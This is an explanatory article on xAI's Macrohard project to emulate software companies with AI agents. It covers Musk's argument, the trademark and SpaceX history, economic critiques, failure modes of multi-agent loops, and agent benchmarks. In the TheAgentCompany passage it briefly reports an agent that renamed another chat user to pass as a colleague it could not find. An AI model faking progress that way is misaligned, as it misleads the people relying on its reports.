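# Macrohard: xAI's project to emulate software companies with AI

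## What Macrohard is and where it came from

Macrohard is a project to build AI agents that can do the work of a whole software company, from writing and testing programs to running the office. Elon Musk announced it in August 2025 at xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, and took the name from his old joke about Microsoft. In February 2026, xAI made Macrohard one of its four divisions and put Toby Pohlen, a member of the founding team, in charge. Pohlen left within weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in mid-March that the project was on "pause". Since March, xAI, by then part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has shared the work with his car company Tesla. Musk also calls the joint project Digital Optimus, after Tesla's humanoid robot.

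The public has so far seen only parts of Macrohard. In August 2026 the company released Grok Bot, an always-on agent with its own computer, and in December the SpaceX and Tesla teams showed Groktimus, a model that operates a computer in real time. Neither emulates an entire software company. Much of what outsiders know about the larger plan comes from Musk's posts on X, his social network, and from one staff meeting that he published.

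### Models, agents and the machines they use

xAI's main product is Grok. The name covers both a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next; when someone types a question, it writes an answer fragment by fragment. People in the field say "model" for short, and many current models take in pictures, sound and video as well as text. Grok had a modest share of the market when Macrohard became a division. Babu and Hu, writing for Reuters in February 2026, cited January figures from the analytics firm Similarweb: Grok.com had about 3.4% of the traffic to AI chatbots, against 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini.

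An agent is a model that uses tools or a computer over many steps until it finishes a task or gives up, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for the next question. An agent asked to update a payroll program for a new tax rate might open the code, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try something else. The model chooses each step, and ordinary software carries it out and feeds back the result.

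How an agent operates other software matters a great deal for Macrohard. Some programs have an API, an interface made for other programs, through which an agent can send and receive text. Office workers rarely see an API and instead use the graphical interface, which is the windows, buttons and menus on the screen. An agent that works the same way has to find the right button in a picture of the screen and move the pointer to it. This is harder than sending text, but it lets the agent work with programs whose makers never planned for AI to use them.

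A virtual machine is software that behaves like a complete computer, with its own operating system, disk and screen. One physical server can run many of them, so an operator can give each agent its own machine without buying a PC for each one. If an agent breaks something, the operator can delete that machine and start a fresh copy. Virtual machines also make tests repeatable, since every attempt can begin from the same state.

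### A joke, a plan and a trademark

Musk used the name before the project existed. He posted "Macrohard >> Microsoft" on 25 October 2021 and repeated the line in July 2024, after a Microsoft outage disrupted services around the world, as NDTV recounted when the project began.

Musk described the plan in a post on 13 July 2025, without giving its name. He wrote that xAI was creating a "multi-agent AI software company" in which Grok would spawn hundreds of specialised agents, some for coding and others for generating or understanding images and video, all working together. The system would then imitate people using the resulting software inside virtual machines "until the result is excellent". These imitation users would serve as testers, finding faults for the agents to fix, and the cycle would repeat until the program was good enough. Musk called it "a hard problem with stiff competition"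 and invited readers to guess the company's name.

xAI had settled on the name by 1 August, when its legal entity, X.AI LLC, applied to register MACROHARD as a trademark in the United States. TrademarkDir's *MACROHARD Trademark*, a copy of the public file, puts the application in two classes: class 9, here for software that customers download, and class 42, here mostly for software that they use online. An examiner replied on 22 December 2025 with a "non-final action", a letter raising problems that an applicant can still answer, and the copy lists the application as pending. xAI meanwhile took the claim abroad. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/021* (2026) prints an international registration of 30 January 2026 that extends to Britain and relies on the American filing for its priority date.

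The application covers goods for chatbots, speech, translation, data mining, image recognition and video. It also covers software for writing and executing code, and for designing, coding, running and playing video games with AI. One entry, "autonomous large language models for performing tasks, managing workflows, and interacting with digital systems", comes close to Musk's plan. Another covers programs that imitate human reasoning for legal analysis, strategic planning and professional advice.

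The filing is better evidence of xAI's timing and intent than of what it planned to build. Three weeks before the announcement, xAI was already claiming the name for software products, which suggests it was more than a joke. The list itself is a poor guide to the project's design. SpaceX reused nearly all of its AI wording, alongside entries for satellite antennas and rocket launches, when it applied for a different mark, SPACEXAI, in May 2026, according to the record at the USPTO (2026), the American trademark office. One of the few things SpaceX left out was the bare phrase "agentic artificial intelligence". The Macrohard list also does not mention a screen, a mouse or a keyboard, which later became the centre of the project.

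Musk announced the project on 22 August 2025 in a post asking people to join xAI and help build "a purely AI software company called Macrohard". He said the name was tongue-in-cheek, "but the project is very real!" He reasoned that because companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware themselves, it should in principle be possible to simulate them entirely with AI. Six months later, Law (2026) recalled in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Simulate Entire Companies* that most people had seen the post as "classic Musk" and paid little attention to the reasoning.

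### SpaceX buys xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, Macrohard's parent company, before Macrohard became a division. It announced the purchase on 2 February 2026 in a statement on its website signed by Musk. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), people familiar with the deal said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The purchase brought Grok and X together with SpaceX's rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink.

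Musk's stated reason for it was the electricity that AI needs. He began his memo, which Scientific American quoted, by saying that progress in AI depends on large data centres on the ground, which need immense amounts of power and cooling. He proposed putting data centres in orbit, on as many as a million satellites. The headline of Condon and O'Brien (2026), *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, comes from that argument. SpaceX also planned to sell shares to the public later in the year, and Babu and Hu reported that the listing was meant to help pay for the satellites.

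SpaceX thus acquired Macrohard through a deal made for another purpose. SpaceX designs rocket engines, and within about a week the description of the project mentioned them.

### The February 2026 reorganisation

On 11 February, Musk published the full 45-minute recording of an xAI all-staff meeting. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* dates the meeting to the night of Tuesday, 10 February. Çıtak (2026), in *xAI’s new Macrohard project aims to design rocket engines using AI*, gives the same day and adds that *The New York Times* had covered the meeting before the video came out. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates it to Wednesday, probably because the recording was released that day.

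At the meeting, Musk set out four divisions. Aman Madaan was to lead Grok, which covered the main model and its voice features. Manuel Kroiss was to lead Coding and machine learning infrastructure. Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, was to lead Imagine, which generates pictures and video. Pohlen, who had been a staff research engineer at Google DeepMind before he helped start xAI, was to lead Macrohard.

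Musk's July 2025 post had described coding agents, image and video agents, and imitation users in one system. That plan now appeared to be split up, with Kroiss responsible on paper for the coding agents and Zhang for the image and video agents. At the meeting, Musk said he expected Grok's coding model to become "state of the art" within two or three months. He also thought that, perhaps by the end of the year, people would stop bothering with code because AI would "just" create the binary directly. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a processor runs. Programmers normally write code in a readable language and use another program to translate it into a binary.

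Pohlen was left with the human emulator, an agent that uses a screen, keyboard and mouse as an office worker does. Its role had grown since July, when it was meant to check the software company's output. By February, the emulator was itself what xAI was trying to build. Law reports that Pohlen's goal was a "fully capable, real-time human emulator", able to do anything on a computer that a person can do, "including using advanced tools in engineering and medicine".

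Pohlen's most quoted line from the meeting was "There should be rocket engines fully designed by AI." Engineers design engines with software, so an agent that could operate any program could operate theirs too. It would not necessarily design a good engine, since knowing how to use the software is only a small part of an engineer's skill. Musk went further than Pohlen, telling staff that it should be possible to emulate any company whose output is digital. He thought Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project. Executives described a system that could scale from simple computer use to modelling entire corporations.

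The team had much less than this working. Law said it was already using models that work through typed commands, and that they helped its productivity a great deal. Emulation through the graphical interface was still in development, and xAI had not announced a public release date.

Reporters who watched the same meeting described the division differently. Babu and Hu called it a team that "steers efforts to automate company processes", and Bloomberg called it an AI software company run by digital agents. An automation product would be sold to existing firms, while a software company staffed by agents would compete with some of them. Musk's remarks are consistent with either, and he did not say which would come first.

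It is also not entirely clear why the reorganisation happened when it did. Musk attributed it to growth, telling staff that xAI had reached a certain scale and that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also stressed speed: "What matters is velocity and acceleration." In a post on X the same week, he compared the company to a living organism whose structure has to evolve, and wrote that the change had "required parting ways with some people". But two co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, had just announced their resignations, which left xAI with half of its twelve original co-founders. Musk presented the departures as a result of the new structure, but an outsider could as easily suspect the reverse, and his public statements do not settle the question.

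A month later, on 12 March, Musk wrote that "xAI was not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang announced his exit the same day. Pohlen had already gone, so two of the four division heads from the February meeting had left in just over a month.

### One company, several names

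The company behind Macrohard has changed its name twice since SpaceX bought it. On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and would "just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX" (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). SpaceX filed its trademark application for SPACEXAI that day. The British trademark journal of 22 May still listed X.AI LLC as the owner of the Macrohard mark. The company's account on X made the new name official in early July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

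That name lasted only a few months. In September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "super", giving "super intelligence". On 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he answered, "Yes, we will make that change." He gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's account had changed its name by 2 December, when a South Korean newspaper covered the showing of Groktimus (함, 2026, *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*). The accounts that carried the news were called SpaceX Super Intelligence and Tesla Super Intelligence.

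| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 July 2025 | Musk describes a "multi-agent AI software company" at xAI |
| 1 August 2025 | X.AI LLC applies for the US trademark MACROHARD |
| 22 August 2025 | Musk announces Macrohard by name |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX announces its purchase of xAI |
| 11 February 2026 | Musk publishes the all-hands recording; Macrohard is one of four divisions, under Pohlen |
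| Late February 2026 | Pohlen leaves xAI |
| March 2026 | Macrohard becomes a joint project with Tesla, also under the name Digital Optimus |
| 6 May 2026 | Musk says xAI will become SpaceXAI |
| Early July 2026 | The company officially adopts the name SpaceXAI |
| August 2026 | SpaceXAI releases Grok Bot |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI |
| By 2 December 2026 | The company's account uses the name SpaceX Super Intelligence; Musk shows Groktimus in public |

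## The argument that a software company can be simulated

Musk's announcement of August 2025 went straight from Microsoft's lack of hardware to the conclusion that AI could simulate the company. He supplied most of the missing steps in February 2026, at the xAI all-staff meeting and in a long interview with two hosts. One was the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The other was John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who also released the conversation on his own show, Cheeky Pint. Musk has not set the argument out formally, but his remarks on these three occasions add up to roughly this:

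1. A software company makes no physical goods.
2. Its output is digital: code, files and data.
3. People produce that output by working at computers.
4. AI can learn to do anything that a person does at a computer.
5. AI could therefore produce the company's output without the people.

By February the argument covered any company with digital output, and in the interview Musk included companies that most people consider hardware makers. Nvidia, which designs chips used by much of the AI industry, sends files to a manufacturer in Taiwan. "Apple doesn't make phones," he said. "They send files to China." He also named Meta, Google and Microsoft, which outsources even its Xbox consoles. Patel had just asked how xAI, with reported revenue of about $1 billion, would keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, with revenues of $20 billion and $10 billion. Musk answered that with a human emulator one could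 create "one of the most valuable companies in the world overnight" and reach trillions of dollars in revenue.

Musk arrived at the emulator by asking what is the most AI could do before it has robots. He reasoned that software without a body can only "move electrons" or make people more productive. The upper limit, in his view, is what a person can do at a computer, so an AI that fully emulates such a person would cover every useful task except physical work. He said he would be surprised if the problem were still unsolved at the end of 2026. This limit is only approximate, since ordinary software already does things at a computer that no person could, and one of Musk's own examples depends on that.

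### From customer service to chip design

Musk would begin with customer service. To automate it today, a company usually has to connect the AI to its internal systems through APIs. Many of those systems have none, so someone has to work through old software to build them, which Musk called "extremely slow". A human emulator would not need APIs. Many companies already outsource customer service, and the AI could follow the same instructions and use the same applications as the outside provider. Musk put the market at about 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars, and said there were no barriers to entry.

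Collison asked which kind of work xAI was after. Some tasks are broad, he said, because many people do them and many more could. Others are hard, such as designing a turbine that burns 10% less fuel than the best one known. Musk replied that he had picked customer service because it brings in a lot of money and does not need exceptional people. Once the emulator worked there, xAI would "march up the difficulty curve". An agent that can operate any application could run 1,000 or 10,000 copies of Cadence's and Synopsys's chip-design programs at once and record which inputs lead to which results. Eventually, Musk said, the AI would be able to predict what the chip should look like without the programs. He expected it to handle CAD, the software engineers use to draw parts and machines, in the same way.

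These tasks may differ in more than difficulty. A customer service agent imitates clerks and has plenty of their past work to learn from. Musk's chip designer learns from more simulations than any engineering team could run by hand, and imitation gives it little more than a start. Success at customer service would show that an agent can operate unfamiliar programs reliably. It would be weak evidence that an agent can design chips, because the hard parts of that task are choosing what to try and knowing what the simulation leaves out.

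When Collison asked what xAI's business would look like in a few years, Musk said that making human corporations more productive was "simply a short-term thing". He said companies made up purely of AI and robots would vastly outperform any company with "people in the loop", meaning one where some steps still wait for a person. He compared this to calculation, where "computer" used to be a job title and skyscrapers full of people did sums that a laptop with a spreadsheet can now do. In his comparison, a spreadsheet with just some of its cells calculated by people would be much worse than one calculated entirely by machine. Musk expected companies to make the same shift from people to machines, and quickly.

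### Macrohard in the SpaceX prospectus

SpaceX gave investors a milder account in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The glossary of *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, defines Macrohard as a platform under development. SpaceX wants it to reproduce the work that people do on computers, to "augment" those people, and to create "a fully AI-operated software company". The last two aims are in tension, because augmenting people implies that they keep their jobs, and a fully AI-operated company would not need them.

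Most of the document follows the first idea. SpaceX lists Macrohard under "digital human augmentation" and describes work ranging from coding to management and entire business processes. It expects people to remain "at the center of judgment, creativity, and strategy" and office workers to become managers of agents. Four months earlier, Musk had called that arrangement short-term. The two accounts are compatible if SpaceX plans to sell tools first and run companies without people later, but SpaceX gives no date for the change.

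The company also put a number on the opportunity. It estimates its total addressable market, or TAM, at $28.5 trillion, a figure that Fortune had already reported from the first filing on 20 May. AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the total:

| Part of the AI market | Estimate | How SpaceX arrived at it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise applications, including Macrohard | $22.7 trillion | An outside estimate of the entire digital economy in 2026 |
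| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | Chips needed for the AI work forecast for 2030, times an hourly rental price |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | About 5.5 billion people aged ten and over, times an average of $12 a month |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | Worldwide spending in 2025 |

*SpaceX's galaxy math* (Axios, 2026) defines a total addressable market (TAM) as the most revenue a company could make if it won every potential customer. The clearest example is SpaceX's estimate for consumer subscriptions, which assumes that nearly everyone outside China and Russia, the two countries it excludes, pays for a chatbot.

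The $22.7 trillion has a looser connection to anything SpaceX could sell. It comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, which counts all economic activity that digital technology enables or significantly enhances. That includes devices, internet connections and robots as well as software. SpaceX's total probably counts some of this money twice, because the company lists connectivity, infrastructure and advertising separately. According to TradeArabia's *Digital economy set to hit $28trn next year* (2025), the organisation's worldwide figure was $28 trillion, based on the outlook of more than 400 survey respondents in 26 countries. The $22.7 trillion is probably lower because it excludes China and Russia. The total also depends heavily on what is counted. Forrester's *The Global Digital Economy Will Reach $16.5 Trillion* uses a definition including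 technology spending, online retail and chip manufacturing, and reaches a much smaller total for 2028 even with China included.

None of these totals measures what customers would pay for Macrohard. The wages of people who work at computers would be a closer measure, since an emulator would replace that cost, but SpaceX does not estimate them. A TAM also leaves out the cost of serving customers, the share that competitors take, and any fall in prices when the work becomes cheap. SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes X, had $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025.

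Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Axios that the overall figure was "farcical". The Stratechery newsletter *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space* placed the accompanying chart in the technology industry's long tradition of silly charts. A total addressable market (TAM) is a poor guide to a company's prospects because it can overstate or understate them. Among the earlier cases Axios looked at, Uber claimed a market of $5.7 trillion in 2019, while Amazon's 1997 prospectus mentioned only the $90 billion book trade, which turned out to be far too modest.

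### Do the premises hold?

Microsoft, Musk's original example, does leave manufacturing to others, but its online services run on physical machines in data centres it owns. This is a fairly small problem for the argument, because a company can rent data centres, and an agent could in principle arrange the rental. Apple and Nvidia are harder cases. Apple's engineers handle prototypes and work with factories on how to build them, and Nvidia has to test real chips when they come back from Taiwan. Describing either company as a sender of files leaves out this work, so Musk's argument would have been stronger if he had limited it to software companies.

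Customers also pay a software company for more than its digital output. A bank that buys a database wants the program and someone to fix faults at night and release security updates for the next ten years. Most of this work is digital too, so an agent might do it. But the bank is paying for a promise of future support, which a copy of the company's current files does not provide.

The pandemic supports the premise that people produce a software company's output at computers. When offices closed in the spring of 2020, most software company employees worked from home, and the companies kept releasing products. Nearly everything these employees did passed through a screen, keyboard, microphone or camera, which fits Collison's comparison of the human emulator to a talented remote worker. However, they still relied on what they had learned in the office, including whom to ask and which rules nobody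 followed.

The remaining premise, about AI itself, was a forecast when Musk made it. At the February meeting, Pohlen called computer use one of the last areas where AI was "significantly worse than humans", according to a machine-made transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). A colleague identified in the transcript only as John estimated that 80% to 95% of the world's software has a graphical interface, so an agent that mastered such interfaces could operate most software. How much of an office job agents can do this way has to be measured, and the results have been changing quickly.

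If AI does reach that level, the premises support the conclusion that it could produce a software company's output. Musk claims more than this, because he wants to emulate the company and collect its revenue.

### What a company has besides its output

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist because buying each piece of work on the market adds costs. Buyers have to find sellers, learn their prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. In Coase's account, a company grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else.

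AI agents would change both sides of Coase's comparison. An owner could direct thousands of them without hiring anyone, which favours larger companies. Agents could also search for suppliers and draft contracts at very little cost, which makes it easier to buy from outside. Coase noted that most inventions affect both costs and that the size of companies depends on which one changes more. Musk takes the present form of a software company as given and asks whether AI could do its work. But if agents can write any program on request, customers might have their own agents write the programs they need, leaving a simulated Microsoft with nothing to sell. One reply is that customers would still pay for a program that many others use and test, and for a supplier who answers for its faults.

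Responsibility depends on contracts and liability. When a program loses a client's data, the client wants to know who will pay. An agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so some company has to accept liability for it. Musk's side could answer that a company is already a legal person, separate from its staff. Microsoft's contracts bind Microsoft, whoever works there, and SpaceX could back Macrohard's contracts in the same way. That would settle who signs and pays, but it is less clear how courts and insurers would treat mistakes made with no person involved.

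Customer trust and distribution channels take longer to acquire. Companies buy from Microsoft partly because they already use its other products and know how it behaves when something breaks. Musk's answer, as far as he gives one, is to start where trust and distribution matter least. A client that outsources its customer service keeps its own brand and customers, and needs only to be persuaded that the new provider is cheaper and good enough. SpaceX also has an audience of its own. Grok and X had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, although only 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. Selling to a bank is quite different from attracting consumers to Grok, and SpaceX seems to recognise this. It plans a specialised salesforce for its enterprise products and "forward deployed engineers" who would work inside a client's organisation to get the product running, although Musk had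 told Patel and Collison that no integration would be needed.

Those engineers would also have to deal with what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't fully put into words. A programmer may remember that one old customer's system breaks whenever a certain function changes, but never have written it down. An AI that has learned from manuals and finished code will miss this. It might pick up some of it by watching recordings of employees at work, though these would often not show why the employees did what they did. Collison asked whether xAI's method was to train on vast quantities of human behaviour, and Musk declined to reveal "the most sensitive secrets on a podcast".

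These objections are all stronger against a new company than against an established one. If Microsoft replaced its programmers with agents, it would keep its contracts, customers and sales channels, and it could transfer its tacit knowledge to the agents gradually. A copy of Microsoft would start with none of these. So even if the premises are true, Microsoft, the company Musk set out to imitate, may be best placed to benefit.

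### The bottleneck sum

Musk's spreadsheet analogy is a claim about what happens when people still do some of the work. If a company needs 100 days to release a new product, agents might do 90 days' worth of the work instantly while people still do the other 10 days' worth, such as meeting clients and approving the release. The company would then release the product in 10 days, ten times faster than before, and better agents could not speed it up any further.

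If people keep a share *h* of the original work and agents do the rest *s* times as fast, the company speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of running a program on many processors.

| Share of work left to people | Speed-up with agents 10 times as fast | Speed-up with instantaneous agents |
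| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | No limit |

The calculation assumes that the human tasks come one after another and take as long as before. A company could exceed the limit by having several people do those tasks at the same time, or by giving them better tools. It could also fall short of the limit, because if agents write ten times as much code, people may have ten times as much to review.

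Musk's reply, in effect, is to remove the people who are left. The right-hand column shows why this is attractive. With instantaneous agents, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% makes the company ten times faster again, and the last 1% is then all that limits its speed. The gain from removing that last 1% is much smaller in the middle column, where agents are ten times as fast as people. A company that keeps 1% of the work in human hands reaches 9.2 times its old speed, against 10 times for a company with no people at all. The analogy is persuasive for spreadsheets because they are millions of times faster than clerks. It would be much less persuasive for an emulator that clicks through office programs at closer to a person's pace, although such an emulator could still work all night and in many copies.

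A spreadsheet cell also has one right answer that anyone can check, whereas many of the tasks that companies leave to people have no such answer, or exist because somebody wants a person to make the decision. Some delays come from outside the company. A client's purchasing department may need three months to approve a contract, and a supplier with no employees has to wait as long as any other. AI companies may eventually replace the slow clients too, as Musk could argue, but until then the first AI company has to sell to clients who still have people in the loop.

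Even with a tenfold limit, a software company that worked ten times faster than its rivals at the same quality would probably beat most of them, so existing companies have little reason to feel safe. But the calculation is an argument against the stronger claim that companies which keep a few people will lose badly to those which keep none.

### Who would profit

Musk's remarks about competition are hard to reconcile with his remarks about revenue. He said that customer service has no barriers to entry, and that xAI's rivals would build remote workers too: "Everyone's gonna do it by the way, not just us." If xAI could copy Microsoft overnight, OpenAI or Google could do the same, and could copy xAI's version as well. Competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the agents. A company's market value reflects the profits investors expect from it, so a Microsoft that anyone could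 reproduce would be worth far less than the real one now.

Musk put the customer service market at nearly a trillion dollars and proposed to do the work "for a fraction of the cost". If that fraction were a tenth and the amount of service stayed the same, the market would shrink to about $100 billion, which xAI would have to share with its competitors. The clients would save the other $900 billion and might pass some of it on to their own customers. Lower prices usually increase demand, but people would need to use ten times as much customer service for spending to recover.

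Patel pressed Musk on how xAI would win when every laboratory was trying different data and algorithms. Musk replied that he knew the way because Tesla had taken it with self-driving cars, and that the emulator would be "a self-driving computer, essentially". He would not go into detail. If he is right, xAI might have the market to itself for a while, and even a year's lead could be worth a lot because companies are slow to change suppliers. But any lead is temporary, and the total addressable market given in the prospectus doesn't account for its end.

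Another possible reply is that copies will differ in quality. Musk himself made this point about Nvidia, whose files he called "very, very difficult", and said no other company could make files that good. That is a large part of why Nvidia is so profitable, and it means digital output can be about as hard to copy as anything a factory makes. But an emulator good enough to produce Nvidia's designs would help its owner only while rivals had nothing similar.

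Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, summed up the business plan as building virtual humans and robots and then turning on the "infinite money glitch". In the interview, Musk used that phrase only for Tesla's physical robots, which could build more robots. Collison objected that growth would be limited by land, copper or some other input. Musk conceded that it would not be infinite but thought the economy could still grow by many orders of magnitude. Collison's objection also applies to digital companies, because running each copy of an agent takes chips and electricity, even if making the copy costs almost nothing. If everyone has good agents, whoever owns the chips and the power can charge for them.

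SpaceX makes a similar argument in its prospectus. It believes that physical infrastructure, rather than models, will be the main thing that sets AI companies apart, and that no other AI company controls as much of it. This is probably the best answer to the question of who would profit from Macrohard, but New Space Economy's *SpaceX's $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) points out that a company that supplies electricity to a film studio does not earn the box office receipts. By SpaceX's own figures, AI infrastructure is a $2.4 trillion market, about a tenth the size of the market for enterprise applications. SpaceX intends to sell both, and cheap computing could help it undercut other sellers of agents, but competition would already have lowered prices in that market.

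## AI agents as the staff of a software company

Any profits from Macrohard depend on whether agents can do a software company's work. In a July 2025 post, Musk described how hundreds of Grok's agents would keep building a program and testing it by imitating users until the result was "excellent". He did not say how the agents would divide the work or who would decide that it was finished.

Starting an agent means running another copy of a model with its own instructions and tools. A specialised agent is often just a copy with a narrow job and the documents it needs. Using many agents can be faster because they can work at the same time. It also helps with large programs, whose code may not fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

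### A feature request in the loop

Suppose that a company staffed by agents sells a booking program to hair salons, and a salon owner asks it to let clients move their own appointments. With methods that are common in other multi-agent systems, the loop might go like this:

1. A coordinating agent turns the request into a specification. A client can pick any free slot, the old slot opens up again, and the client and the stylist both get a message.
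2. The coordinator splits up the work. One coding agent changes the database, another the booking page and a third the reminder messages. An image agent draws the new button, and a video agent makes a short clip for the help page.
3. Each coding agent works on its own copy of the program. The coordinator merges their changes into one version.
4. The system installs this version on fresh virtual machines, and the testers start using it. One plays a client with a small phone, and another plays the salon owner on a busy Saturday. An agent that understands video watches recordings of their screens for buttons that jump or overlap.
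5. Two testers choose the same three o'clock slot at the same moment, and the program gives it to both. They report what they did, what they expected and what happened.
6. The database agent changes the program so that it reserves a slot while a client is confirming. The testers repeat all their checks on the new version.
7. When they find nothing more to report, the coordinator releases the feature.

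Human software teams work in much the same way, but usually over days or weeks. Agents could complete several rounds in a night, and a testing agent could repeat the same fifty checks after every change without getting bored. By using the program as customers do, these agents would also find faults that tests of the code alone often miss, such as a confirmation button hidden behind the phone's keyboard.

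### Where the loop can break

The salon owner may have wanted clients to request a new time for her to approve. If so, the coordinator misunderstood her and wrote a specification that lets clients change their appointments immediately. The feature passes every test because the testers checked it against that specification, and more rounds would refine it without correcting the mistake. She would probably notice the problem within a minute of seeing the program, but Musk's description doesn't mention consulting the customer again before the end.

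Testers can also miss the same things the builders missed. A colour treatment at this salon takes two stylists, but the database agent assumed one stylist per appointment. If the testers run on the same model, they are likely to make the same assumption and never try to move a colour treatment. Adding a hundred more testers of the same kind would help less than one might expect.

Conflicting edits are a familiar problem in human teams. The software that programmers use to merge their work warns them when two people have changed the same lines, but it can miss incompatible changes in separate files. The database agent might store an appointment's new time in a new field while the reminder agent, working from an older copy, still reads the old one. Clients who move their appointments then get reminders for the wrong time. The opportunities for such mismatches grow quickly with the size of the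 team, because any two agents can make conflicting changes and 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. Fred Brooks used the same reasoning in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

Agents base later work on errors that nobody catches, even when each agent acts sensibly on the information it has. Once the reminders are wrong, more clients miss their appointments. An agent that studies the salon's figures notices this and proposes a fee for missed appointments. Another agent builds it, and the program starts charging clients who missed appointments because of its wrong reminders.

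### The reliability sum

Small error rates compound quickly over many steps. If a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time.

Checks make success much more likely. If testers catch nine in ten errors and the builders fix each one properly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time.

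| Share of errors that checks catch | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

A real project is more forgiving than this calculation in one respect, because many errors are harmless or are found later. But the calculation also leaves out the new errors that agents make while fixing old ones. Its most important assumption is that the checks miss errors independently of one another. Two testers who each catch nine errors in ten will together catch 99 in 100 if their oversights are unrelated, but only 90 if they miss exactly the same errors.

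This is a reason to have a different company's model do some of the testing. Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceXAI's Grok Bot would be able to use outside models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026). Musk wanted the system to pick the most suitable model for each job, but the same connection could supply testers that do not share Grok's training. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same internet text, so their mistakes will overlap.

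### Early simulated companies

Researchers had tried staffing a software company with agents two years before Musk's post. In ChatDev, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2023, copies of a language model played a chief executive, programmers, reviewers and testers, who worked through a project by talking in pairs. It produced small programs in minutes, for less than a dollar each. In MetaGPT, which Hong and colleagues introduced the same year, agents followed written procedures and passed each other requirements and designs as structured documents, because free conversation tended to spread errors.

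*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated software firm with its own code storage, files, chat system and AI colleagues. The agents attempted 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and personnel, and the best agent initially completed 24% of them. In one well-known failure, an agent that could not find the right colleague in the chat system gave another user that colleague's name. The models tested are now far out of date, but the benchmark showed early on that office work involves getting information from other people as well as producing files.

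### Paid freelance work

The best-known measure of agents on paid work is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The benchmark consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, took a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200.

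An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human graders compare each result with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The headline score is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark appeared, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Graders found amateurish quality in nearly half of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in more than a third. Some were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

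Scores have risen quickly since then. The July 2026 figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model or agent | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
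| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

xAI's Grok 4, a model from 2025, scored 2.08%. Part of the general rise comes from better conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 on a project, while Fable 5 had $150 and up to 24 hours, on a virtual machine with more than 30 professional programs. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, against an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending was lower, because the researchers set the limit so that few projects would reach it, but the sum shows how much failed attempts add to the price of agents' work.

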